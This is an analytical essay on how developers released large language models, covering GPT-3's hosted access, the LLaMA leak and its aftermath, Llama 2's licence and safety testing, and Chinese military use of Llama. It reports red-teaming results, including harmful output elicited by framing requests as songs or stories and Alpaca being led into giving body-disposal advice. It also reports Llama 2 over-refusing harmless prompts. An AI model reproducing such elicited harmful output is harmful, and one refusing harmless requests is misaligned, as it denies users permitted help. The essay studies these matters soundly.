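Ben Cottier studied how other developers handled models of this kind in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. The project took about 500 hours, mostly in 2022, and included interviews or emails with around 30 experts. Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it generated text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, used its whole network for every input, and had taken at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. He searched an existing database of AI models for systems above that compute threshold and added others from experts and a survey of Chinese models. He then selected nine for close study, including GPT-3, based on their similarity to GPT-3 and how much it had influenced them. Two of the nine, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, didn't meet his definition, but he included them because they appeared to be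 failed attempts at a GPT-3-like model.

All nine developers published their model's design and training settings. Five kept the training code private, and only the makers of GPT-NeoX-20B released their full training data. Outsiders could not obtain the weights of a GPT-3-like model until May 2022, when Meta offered OPT-175B's weights to approved researchers. The table compares some of the releases that Cottier discusses.

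| Model | Developer | What outsiders received | Main reasons, stated or apparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | A paper and hosted access | Revenue, running costs, control over misuse |
| Gopher | DeepMind | A paper | Harm from the spread of a model that needed more safety work |
| LaMDA and PaLM | Google | Papers | Ethical concerns, according to a former engineer |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | A paper and hosted access, free at entry level | Wider access to AI, and the company's business of selling access |
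| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, a volunteer collective | Weights, code and data | Independent research, including research on safety |

Some developers also delayed their papers. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier, and thinks both waited partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. These are rough guesses about a form of restraint that outsiders would normally never notice.

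EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience collaboration, which published the model BLOOM, responded to the closed releases with open ones. All three argued that independent researchers needed direct access to large models to study their faults. They considered an API inadequate because its owner limits how much users can generate and how they can fine-tune the model.

Withholding GPT-3 also worked for much longer than withholding GPT-2. The Brown students' copy of GPT-2 appeared after six months, while an open model as good as GPT-3, built by Meta, took 23 months. Rethink Priorities estimates that Meta spent $6 million on computing for its model, including trial runs, which is more than a hundred times what the students used. Most of the extra delay came from the cost of training, which OpenAI's release policy did not affect.

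Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers of the time (Google, DeepMind and OpenAI) would on average become more closed, and 65% confident that Google would publish fewer of its best language models. He expected the developers to care more about staying ahead and protecting intellectual property than about the benefits of openness, such as prestige and easier recruitment. He thought this outcome would be good overall. He acknowledged that he was generalising from a few cases in one narrow field.

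Solaiman found the same trend in a larger set of systems from 2018 to 2022. Limited releases of language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed near the open end of the scale, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Image, audio and video generators followed a similar pattern, with a sharp rise in closed systems after 2021. OpenAI most often chose something between fully closed and fully open, and Google and DeepMind most often chose fully closed. The timeline doesn't establish the cause, because the largest models were also the riskiest, the most expensive to build and the most likely to belong to a big company.

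### Safety or revenue

The commercial explanation for hosting GPT-3 has strong support. In March 2019, a month after it withheld GPT-2, OpenAI announced that it would become a "capped-profit" company. According to TechTalks, there were clear signs that OpenAI was becoming a product company, including a supercomputer that Microsoft said in May 2020 was built exclusively for OpenAI. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products (OpenAI, 2020). It could hardly have sold such a licence if anyone could download the weights.

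Other developers' choices also fit their business interests. Nvidia, which makes the chips most developers use to train their models, published the code for its language model Megatron but withheld the weights. The code encourages people to train models on Nvidia's hardware, which they might not have needed to do if they had the weights.

Revenue is a weaker explanation for the conditions OpenAI attached to access. A company interested only in income would not want to turn customers away or delay their products for a review. A shortage of computing power might explain the waiting list, but not the questions about who would use each product and how they might abuse it.

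The best evidence that safety mattered comes from Google. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer there, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the main reason Google withheld its language models, and that the company was very sceptical of putting generative models even into internal products. Trade secrecy explains why Google would keep a model from competitors, but not why it would hesitate to use the model itself. Fear of embarrassment could explain that hesitation, and Turc conceded that talk of ethics can sound like public relations. DeepMind's position is similar, since it gave up any income from Gopher by not offering access.

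Secrecy is also a weak explanation for OpenAI's choice, because the company published the insight its strongest competitors lacked. According to Cottier, Google and DeepMind already had the staff, data and computers to build such a model, but did not realise how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with size. By December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. Hosting kept the weights from universities, small companies and would-be misusers, but OpenAI's strongest competitors could use the paper to build their own models.

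Revenue is enough to explain why OpenAI hosted GPT-3, but concern about misuse better explains whom it let in and on what terms. Both motives favored withholding the weights, so this period cannot show which one OpenAI would have put first if they had conflicted there. They did conflict over the waiting list and the review. OpenAI cited better safeguards when it dropped each one, and each change also made its product easier to buy.

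### How the research community responded

Researchers had already accepted that developers might keep weights private. In September and October 2019, before OpenAI published the largest GPT-2, the survey for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* went to 3,030 people with papers at leading machine learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of it. 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Answers from university and industry researchers did not differ significantly. The norm of openness applied mainly to methods and results, and OpenAI largely followed it when it published the GPT-3 paper and withheld the weights.

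In the same survey, 59% of respondents agreed that institutions should review potentially harmful work before publication (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety. NeurIPS soon acted on the idea. For its 2020 meeting, it required authors for the first time to submit a statement of their work's broader impact, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advice from ethics reviewers. In 2021 it replaced the separate statement with checklist questions about possible harms, but it kept the ethics review. The checklist and the review applied to papers and didn't govern how companies released models.

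The Partnership on AI ran a project on publication norms, and Stanford University called on the field to develop norms for releasing large models. Solaiman credits both with making room for discussion, but their guidance was voluntary for developers.

Hosted access spread more easily because a company could adopt it alone and earn money from it. By the end of 2021, AI21 Labs and the Chinese company Inspur were also offering large language models through APIs. AI21 Labs later worked with OpenAI on shared guidelines for deploying such models. OpenAI kept its own language models hosted for years. In spring 2025 it announced that it would publish an open model, which Fortune (2025) noted would be its first since GPT-2.

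## Gated downloads and the LLaMA leak of March 2023

OpenAI kept its language models on its own servers, but Meta tried gated downloads, which give the weights only to approved applicants. It released OPT-175B this way in May 2022 and LLaMA in February 2023. A week after Meta announced LLaMA, someone put its weights on a public file-sharing network. In July, Meta published the next version for anyone to download.

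### How a gated download works

In a gated download, a researcher applies for access, the developer checks who the applicant is, the applicant accepts a licence, and the developer sends a link to the files. Meta promised in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) to decide case by case on applications from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories. The licence allowed only noncommercial research.

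It is unclear how closely Meta checked applicants. According to a May 2023 New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, people gave Meta an email address, and the company vetted them before letting them download the files. The Decoder wrote that many Reddit users reported that Meta had granted access without asking much. The New York Times (2023) later reported that 4,000 outside researchers had received the model and that there had been over 100,000 requests.

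The weakness of gated downloads is that the developer cannot see a recipient pass the files on. The licence binds only the person who accepted it, so it gives the developer no control over what strangers do with a copy.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of passing the files on, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were one in a thousand, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of no leak would be about 90% with 100 recipients and less than 2% with 4,000. Raising it back to 90% with 4,000 recipients would take vetting strict enough to lower *p* to about one in 38,000, which checking an email address can't do.

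OPT-175B had a similar gate and seems not to have leaked for at least ten months, judging by Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, which called the LLaMA leak the first of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. OPT-175B's size probably helped, because far fewer people could have used a stolen copy of it than of LLaMA. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, OPT-175B takes up about 350 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA takes up about 26 gigabytes and, by Meta's account, beat GPT-3 on many tests.

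Stable Diffusion had leaked earlier, 12 days after its hosted release began, but Stability AI had already planned to publish the weights, so the leak only shortened the time set aside for preparation. Meta, by contrast, had announced no plan to open LLaMA to the public.

### Why Meta put LLaMA behind a gate

Meta had been less careful with Galactica, a model for scientific writing that it released before LLaMA. In November 2022 it published Galactica with open weights and a public demonstration. Users soon got it to cite papers that did not exist and to write about the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta shut the demonstration down after three days. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said Meta gated LLaMA because the last time it had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face" (Goldman, 2024, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around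 Llama*).

The New York Times gives a second reason, citing people familiar with the discussions. LeCun's researchers in Paris wanted to release the model, then called Genesis, as open source, but Meta's legal and policy teams objected. The teams reminded Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook after the 2016 election. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned him that openness could attract regulators already pursuing the company. The two explanations are compatible, since both concern the blame Meta would take if people misused the model.

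| Model | Release | Who could get the weights | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Approved researchers | No leak reported by March 2023 |
| Galactica | November 2022 | Anyone | Meta closed the demonstration after three days |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Approved researchers | Torrent after one week |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Anyone who accepted the licence | Commercial use allowed, with some limits |

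If we treat the public's discoveries about Galactica as a safety finding, Meta took about three months to respond, and the finding led it to restrict its next release more tightly. However, LeCun explained the change by citing the anger over Galactica, not the faults that caused that anger.

### The leak and the attempt to contain it

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. On 3 March, a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a torrent of the model files. A torrent lets people download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server, so shutting down one machine would not stop the downloads. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone submitted a request to add the torrent link to Meta's code page.

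The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that an engineer, Matthew Di Ferrante, compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched. Meta refused to discuss where the leak had come from.

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped spread the model, described the first days in an interview he posted online as shawwn (2023). He had started downloading the torrent, which would take more than 16 hours. He found the leaker's own download link among the files that had already arrived, apparently included by mistake. It still worked and downloaded the model from Meta's servers at high speed. He made the link public, and Meta disabled it within two hours. About 90 minutes later he had put a full copy on a storage service that does not charge for downloads, and he assumed that thousands of people used it.

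Meta could disable the link, which led to its own machines, but not Presser's copy. Presser thought Meta had probably generated a separate link for each approved person and could therefore identify the leaker. Identifying the leaker might discourage the next recipient from leaking, but it would not recover the files.

Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites that hosted the weights, calling one copy an "unauthorized distribution" of its property, and at least one GitHub page went offline. Clement Delangue, the head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, cautioned users against uploading the weights. Such requests work on companies that want to stay within the law, but they had no effect on the torrent.

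Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model had ended up "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA* similarly observed that conscientious researchers would obey Meta's licence, while bad actors would use the leaked copy. Stella Biderman, who directs the research group EleutherAI, worried about the damage to trust, because a company that shares a model in good faith and sees it leaked has less reason to share again.

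### Cheap derivatives

Meta released LLaMA as a raw model that continued text and had not been fine-tuned for conversation. Many early users thought it was poor. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, which made the model repeat itself, and got much better text after changing them. Others ran it on cheaper machines. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory, and another user ran the largest version on a single data-centre chip of a kind that rents for a few dollars an hour.

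On 6 March Presser guessed that a clever research group would turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within a year or so. The same month, a group at Stanford University announced a first attempt, Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Training a model like LLaMA from scratch takes hundreds of specialised chips and tens of millions of dollars, according to the NZ Herald article, while anyone with the weights can build on them for a fraction of that.

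The Stanford group put a demonstration online but held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. One of its researchers, Moussa Doumbouya, soon got the system to explain how to dispose of a dead body without being caught and to write in support of Hitler's views. In a private chat he compared distributing the technology to leaving "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store". Stanford removed the demonstration, and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who led the project, said the team had become increasingly concerned about misuse outside research. The group changed its release practice within weeks of seeing what its model could do, much faster than any company in this case.

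### Misuse that people predicted and misuse that they found

Predictions of misuse followed immediately. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". CyberScoop predicted that LLaMA could easily produce spam and disinformation, but would need further fine-tuning to produce malware or instructions for explosives. Presser thought the benefits would far outweigh the harm, but could imagine a program that phoned elderly people all day to trick them into giving their bank details.

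Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists whom The Verge quoted, replied that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, but that there seemed to be no documented cases. They defined malicious use narrowly, leaving out students who cheat and websites full of machine-written spam because these uses are not meant to cause harm. They also replied only a few days after the leak, which was too early to say much about LLaMA.

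On 6 June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sent Zuckerberg the most detailed public criticism of the release. In the letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they named spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment as likely uses. They accepted that open models help research and competition, but argued that developers can update and control a centralised model more effectively when people abuse it. They also wrote that Meta appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk, though it should have expected the model to spread.

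The letter gives little evidence of harm that had already happened. It mentions people who used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and the Alpaca demonstration. In the version from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2023), the Tinder footnote cites an article about people "trying" to improve their matches, and the Alpaca footnote cites an article whose headline gives invented answers and rising costs as the reasons the demonstration was removed.

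The senators also compared LLaMA with ChatGPT. When asked for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and begs for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. But ChatGPT had been through safety training and LLaMA had not, so the result would have been the same without the leak. The clearest example of abuse from the first weeks, a chatbot called BasedGPT that Discord users prompted into hate speech, also did not depend on the leak. Its maker, Alfredo Ortega, said he had obtained LLaMA through a legitimate download.

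None of this measures the harm that the leak caused. That would require counting the frauds and disinformation campaigns that used LLaMA, and estimating how many would have gone ahead with another tool. Open models such as GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM were already available, and anyone with an account could use ChatGPT. Nobody could make the count, because people could run LLaMA without using Meta's servers, so Meta could not monitor them as OpenAI could monitor GPT-3 users. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, and predictions of harm were almost impossible to refute.

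LeCun's defence was that small numbers of people could already produce disinformation and hate speech, and that social networks could stop both from spreading. This is a reasonable answer for propaganda but not for phishing, where each message goes straight to its victim.

More serious uses came to light later. Goldman cites a November 2024 Reuters report that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. Meta had openly published several versions by then, so the report is more relevant to open release in general than to the leak.

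### Whether the leak moved Meta towards open release

Meta at first defended its gated release. A spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said the current strategy balanced "responsibility and openness". The Verge attributes part of this statement to Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research. Guzman (2023) adds in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta did not intend to give up its open research practices.

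On 26 April, 54 days after the torrent appeared, Zuckerberg told investors on a call that Meta had made LLaMA available only to researchers and hoped to make later work "even more open than that" (The Stack, 2023). His reasons were commercial. He said that most companies training such models had business reasons to keep them closed. If Meta helped to create an open alternative, much of the industry might adopt and improve the same tools, which would make it easier for other companies to connect to Meta's products. In his prepared remarks, reproduced in Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), he described LLaMA as "quite popular" and did not mention the leak.

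LeCun made a similar case in May, telling The New York Times that "the platform that will win will be the open one". In June Zuckerberg defended openness again at an internal meeting and on Lex Fridman's podcast. According to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*, he responded to safety concerns by saying that current systems were still limited and that Meta's were much smaller than Google's or OpenAI's. He accepted that Meta would have to reconsider if AI came close to superintelligence. He also said on the podcast that outside programmers had found ways to run LLaMA with much less computing power, which saved Meta money too. He said the company was still deciding how to release the next version.

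On 18 July, 137 days after the torrent, Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use. Six weeks earlier, the senators had asked in their letter whether Meta had considered offering models through an API instead.

Interviews that Goldman published in November 2024 provide the most direct evidence that the leak mattered. LeCun recalled that he and other leaders were surprised by how many developers and researchers wanted the leaked model. People wrote to him, to Zuckerberg and to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, urging Meta to open it fully. These messages led to weekly calls on whether to publish the next model openly. Some executives asked how Meta could charge for a product that customers were used to getting free, and what would happen if somebody used the model for hacking. LeCun and Pineau argued for release, and Zuckerberg eventually agreed.

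This account relies on memory, which can be wrong, and LeCun had wanted open release all along. When Facebook recruited him in 2013, his first question was whether it would publish its work. The New York Times also reports that the dispute between his researchers and the lawyers began before the leak, and that Zuckerberg had already set up weekly meetings on AI in January. Both the wish to publish and the fear of falling behind OpenAI therefore predated the leak. The leak could add only evidence of demand, and even that role is uncertain. The 100,000 applications would have shown demand without it, though publicity from the leak may have prompted many of them.

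The leak probably also made a second gate hard to defend inside Meta, though this is an inference. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, later compared the attempt to contain LLaMA to Swiss cheese. The failure of gated access was a reason either to keep the next model on a company's own servers or to publish it, and the business case decided which. OpenAI sold access to its models and would have lost income by publishing them, while Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that open release "doesn't undercut our revenue". Google, which had its own products to protect, drew the opposite conclusion from Meta. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president, said in May 2023 that the company wanted to think more carefully before giving away code or details, because of possible misuse.

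Meta's later behavior also suggests that its openness depended on its business position. By 2025, according to Quartz, Meta executives had discussed investing less in Llama and perhaps using closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Zuckerberg did not mention open source in a memo on superintelligence.

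## The Llama 2 licence and published safety testing

When Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, it stopped vetting applicants and instead asked them to accept a licence. People still had to give their contact details on a form before downloading, but the form did not ask how they planned to use the model, and approval could come within minutes. The original LLaMA had no safety training, but for Llama 2 Meta published a long account of how it had trained and tested the chat versions for safety.

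### What the licence allows and forbids

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* gives users a free, worldwide right to use, copy, alter and pass on the weights. Unlike LLaMA's licence, it allows commercial use.

| Clause | What it says | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | Anyone who passes on the model or a version built from it must include the licence | Keeping the other terms attached to copies |
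| 700-million-user limit | Companies above the limit when Llama 2 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which it may refuse | Competition |
| Improving other models | Users may not use Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model | Competition |
| Acceptable use policy | Users may not use the model for a list of harmful purposes | Safety |
| Lawsuits | The licence ends for anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama 2 infringes their intellectual property | Protecting Meta |
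| Termination | Meta may end the licence of a user who breaks it, and the user must then delete the model | Enforcement |

The 700-million-user limit applies only to organisations that had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the release. A start-up that passed the figure later would not need Meta's permission. The clause therefore affects only a few companies that were already very large. Safety can hardly be the reason for it, since such companies are easier to identify and hold to account than small ones.

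The Llama 2 licence bars people from using the model to improve other models, except those built from Llama 2. A competitor therefore cannot use Llama 2 to write training examples for its own model. The rule also limits some safety research, because a university group cannot use Llama 2's answers to train a different family of models to refuse harmful requests.

The licence deals with safety in its acceptable use policy. The policy bans illegal activity and violations of other people's rights, including harassment and writing malicious code. It also bans uses that could cause death or injury, including weapons, military applications and espionage. Banned forms of deception include fraud, disinformation, spam and passing off the model's text as human writing. Anyone who builds a product on Llama 2 must tell its users about known dangers. Meta set up an address for reporting violations, but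 the licence does not require licensees to keep records or let Meta inspect their systems.

### Earlier licences with use restrictions

Other developers attached lists of forbidden uses to downloadable weights before Meta did. BigScience published BLOOM under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) in July 2022, and Stable Diffusion came out under a similar one, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, in August. Both licences allow commercial use and require anyone who passes on the model, or a version built from it, to impose the same restrictions on the next user. BLOOM's list covers harassment and impersonation, as well as medical advice and use in law enforcement or asylum cases.

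These licences also call for users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, because developers cannot repair a model that people have already downloaded. A user who complied would replace a flawed model with the corrected one, which is about as close as a contract can come to giving developers the control they have over a hosted model.

Llama 2's licence has no such duty to update. Like the RAIL licences, it restricts uses and applies those restrictions to later copies, but it adds the two clauses aimed at competitors. It also bans military use, which BLOOM's list does not mention.

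### How Meta trained and tested the chat models

Meta released each size of Llama 2 as a base model, which continues text, and as a chat model, which answers requests. As Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2*, the chat models went through three kinds of safety training:

1. Annotators wrote prompts designed to produce harmful answers, along with the safe answers that the model should give, and Meta fine-tuned the model on these examples.
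2. After a few thousand examples, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compared several answers to the same prompt and chose the safest. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices, and Meta trained the chat model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.
3. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of hostile prompts, collected the safer answers that resulted, and trained the model to give them without the instruction.

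To see how much the safety data mattered, Meta trained six versions of the model, each on about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour and a different share, from none to all, of roughly 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores rose as the share increased, and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. Meta's own reward models produced both scores, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people outside the company would have judged the answers. More safety data also made the model refuse more harmless requests. It refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts in this way, but far more of the 210 prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

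More than 350 people took part in the red-teaming, including Meta employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Some were experts in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Each worked in a group that focused on one type of harm or one style of attack, and rated how risky each conversation was. Over several months, Meta repeatedly used the conversations for further safety training and had people attack the new version. The testers found, for example, that early versions often produced harmful content when asked for it as a song or a story.

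Meta tracked progress with a simple rate:

γ = successful attacks ÷ (testers × hours)

For the 7-billion-parameter model, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. One tester would thus have needed about 33 minutes on average to find a successful attack at the start, and about 2 hours and 13 minutes at the end. On average, each new version resisted 90% of the attacks that had worked on the one before. Despite these improvements, a determined person could still get a harmful answer in an afternoon. Touvron and colleagues also tested whether the models could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. They described the findings as marginal and said they had mitigated them, but published no figures. All the red-teaming targeted answers in English.

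For the final evaluation, Meta used 1,351 single prompts and 623 longer conversations. Three annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, and Meta counted an answer as a violation if most of them rated it 1 or 2, meaning unsafe. The 34-billion-parameter chat model had a violation rate of 4.45%, compared with 3.88% for Falcon, an open model from another developer. Falcon often answered in only one or two sentences, which may have made it look safer but less useful. For most other models, the paper shows the rates only in a chart. Touvron and colleagues concluded that the Llama 2 chat models did as well as or better than their competitors, including ChatGPT, but warned that the raters had applied content standards likely to favour Llama 2.

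Public pressure cannot explain most of this work. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal complained about the lack of risk assessment for LLaMA only 42 days before the release of Llama 2, but the red-teaming alone had taken several months. Meta also had a commercial reason to do the work. Touvron and colleagues wrote that heavy fine-tuning made closed products such as ChatGPT safer and easier to use, and that no open model was yet a suitable substitute. Meta would have needed much of the same training to compete with those products.

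### The base models

The base models came without safety training. Meta also chose not to filter toxic material out of the training data, partly because training on hate speech can make a model better at detecting it, and partly because heavy filtering can remove text about some minorities. Meta classed about 0.2% of the documents as probably toxic.

On ToxiGen, a test that checks for hateful text about different groups, 24.6% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. The base model did slightly worse than its predecessor, the largest LLaMA model, which had scored 21.77%. Touvron and colleagues wrote that developers should use the base models only after "significant safety tuning".

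That advice could only influence people who intended to follow it. Someone who wanted a model without refusals did not need to get around the chat model's safety training, because Meta offered the base model on the same terms. The red-teaming results describe how the chat model responds to requests, and do not cover people who start from the base model or fine-tune the safety training away.

### The withheld 34-billion-parameter model

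Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes but published only the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In a footnote, Touvron and colleagues explained that they were delaying the 34-billion-parameter model "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team". The case is unusual because Meta's stated reason for holding back the model was a lack of safety evidence. OpenAI, by contrast, had published GPT-2's larger sizes after finding no strong evidence of harm.

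The model's chat version had the highest violation rate of the four sizes, at 4.45% of 1,974 prompts. That is about 88 violations, only 11 more than Falcon's 77, and chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The available results seem to have justified more testing without settling whether the model was unsafe.

Red-teaming also explains only part of the decision. It would have helped Meta improve the chat version, but Meta held back the base version too, even though it released the other three base models without safety training. Disappointing performance may have played a part. The 34-billion-parameter base model scored 24.2 in mathematics, below the 13-billion-parameter model's 28.7, though it did better than the smaller model in most other areas.

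Meta seems never to have released the general model, and Epoch AI's *Llama 2-34B* still lists its weights as closed. But on 24 August 2023, 37 days after releasing Llama 2, Meta published Code Llama, a family of models for programming. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) report in *Code Llama* that the 34-billion-parameter version started from the withheld model's weights and was trained on another 500 billion tokens (short pieces of text), mostly computer code. Meta released it under the same licence as Llama 2, again in one version with safety training and others without.

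The further training changed the weights substantially, so Code Llama was more than a renamed copy of the withheld model. About 7% of the new data was ordinary language, which Rozière and colleagues included so that the model would keep its general skills. Anyone could now download a model with those skills and fine-tune it. The delay to the general model, which had no end date, therefore offered protection for little more than five weeks.

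### Whether anyone can enforce the terms

Meta can use its legal rights under the Llama 2 licence only if it learns of a violation, identifies the user and has a realistic way to enforce a court's decision. The agreement sends disputes to the courts of California, where a lawsuit is a serious threat to an American company but a weak one to a criminal or a foreign army.

The terms are therefore easiest to enforce where they protect Meta's business. A company with 700 million users cannot easily hide a product built on Llama 2, and its lawyers will probably read the licence before development starts. Meta cannot see what a fraudster does with the model on a private computer. Meta is not publicly known to have sued anyone or ended a licence for breaking the acceptable use policy. Some companies may have dropped risky products after reading the policy, but outsiders cannot know how many.

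Two reports published on 1 November 2024 showed that researchers linked to the Chinese military were using Llama. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, described a June 2024 paper by six researchers, including some from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. They had built ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) surveyed Chinese research more widely.

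| Researchers | Base model | Purpose | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy of Military Science and partners | A 13-billion-parameter Llama | Intelligence and military questions | Better scores than Vicuna-13B, a chatbot built on LLaMA |
| AVIC, a state aircraft maker | Llama 2 | Choosing how to jam enemy radar | Scores about 25% to 31% higher in a simulation |
| NORINCO, a state arms maker | Llama 2 | Controlling simulated forces in exercises | Exploratory research |
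| Police researchers | Llama | Processing reports and supporting decisions | Under study |

ChatBIT probably wasn't built on Llama 2. Pomfret and Pang call its base "Llama 2 13B" but date the release to February 2023, when Meta released the original LLaMA. Cheung also connects the model to Llama 2, but cites the original LLaMA paper and gives a training set of one trillion tokens, which fits LLaMA-13B, since Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* also names Llama-13B. If this is right, the researchers used the original, gated model and got it either through Meta's gated access or from a leaked copy. Gated access and the Llama 2 licence would then both have failed to keep Meta's models from military researchers, since the AVIC and NORINCO work used Llama 2.

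The evidence of military benefit is much weaker than the evidence that the researchers broke the terms. They fine-tuned ChatBIT on only 100,000 military dialogues, and Joelle Pineau of Meta doubted that so little data could achieve much. The paper's scores mostly measure how closely an answer matches the wording of a reference text, which is a poor guide to whether an officer could rely on the answer. Pomfret and Pang could not establish whether anyone had put the tool into service. Cheung described the licence restrictions as "paper tigers" and considered the work significant as the first substantial evidence that Chinese military experts were systematically trying to use open models.

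### Meta's response

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also argued that a single outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in the technology and Chinese companies were releasing their own open models. This argument about marginal risk is reasonable for ChatBIT. But in making it, Meta also concedes that the ban had not prevented the use, and the argument would not apply if Meta published a model well ahead of anything available in China.

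On 4 November, three days after the reports, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) presented this as support for American security and leadership. One partner, Scale AI, was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Chinese researchers had done much the same without permission, as *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) pointed out. Meyer doubted that the announcement was a reaction to the reports, because Meta could hardly have assembled so many partners in a few days.

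The exception shows that the military ban let Meta choose which armed forces could use Llama lawfully, because Meta owns the model and can permit uses that its licence forbids. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, discusses the policy change among cases in which Western companies and governments appeared to ignore their own ethical principles.

Some US politicians wanted a legal restriction instead. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the reports showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, a bill on export controls. According to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), the bill could have effectively prohibited American developers from publishing weights. Congress did not pass it. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* still relied on an acceptable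 use policy. By then, five months after the reports and about ten months after the June paper, Meta had not restricted its releases in response.

### The case for and against use restrictions

Meta calls Llama open source, but much of the open-source software movement disagrees. Bathgate (2023), in *Meta's Llama 2 is the 'first' free ChatGPT competitor*, reported experts' objections within days of the release. Interconnects' *Llama 2* described the model as an open release that was useful to the open-source community but was not open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, later published a definition for AI. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, quotes its requirement that people can use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", and can study, modify and share it. Llama's restrictions violate the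 first condition, and the second is hard to meet without the training data.

The dispute is partly about the name. Critics cited by Foster speak of "open washing", in which a company gains a reputation for openness while keeping control. Another objection is that the restrictions may hinder careful users more than dangerous ones. A company's lawyers have to decide what counts as "operation of critical infrastructure" or as unauthorised medical practice, and may reject a harmless project because the answer is unclear, whereas people who intend harm do not ask lawyers.

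The best argument for restrictions is that many potential misusers are ordinary businesses that want to keep their customers and their access to cloud services, so restrictions can be useful without stopping the most determined misusers. These businesses can see from a licence what the developer considers unacceptable, and a hosting platform can cite it as a clear reason to remove a product. The developer can also use it to act against a company whose conduct is harmful but not clearly illegal. These benefits are plausible, but the lack of public enforcement makes it hard to show that they have occurred. Since nobody should expect a licence to restrain an army, the Chinese military research is a poor test of them.

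The two clauses aimed at competitors need a separate defence, because someone can support a ban on fraud without accepting that Meta should decide whether a large rival may use the model.

### How the terms spread and then loosened

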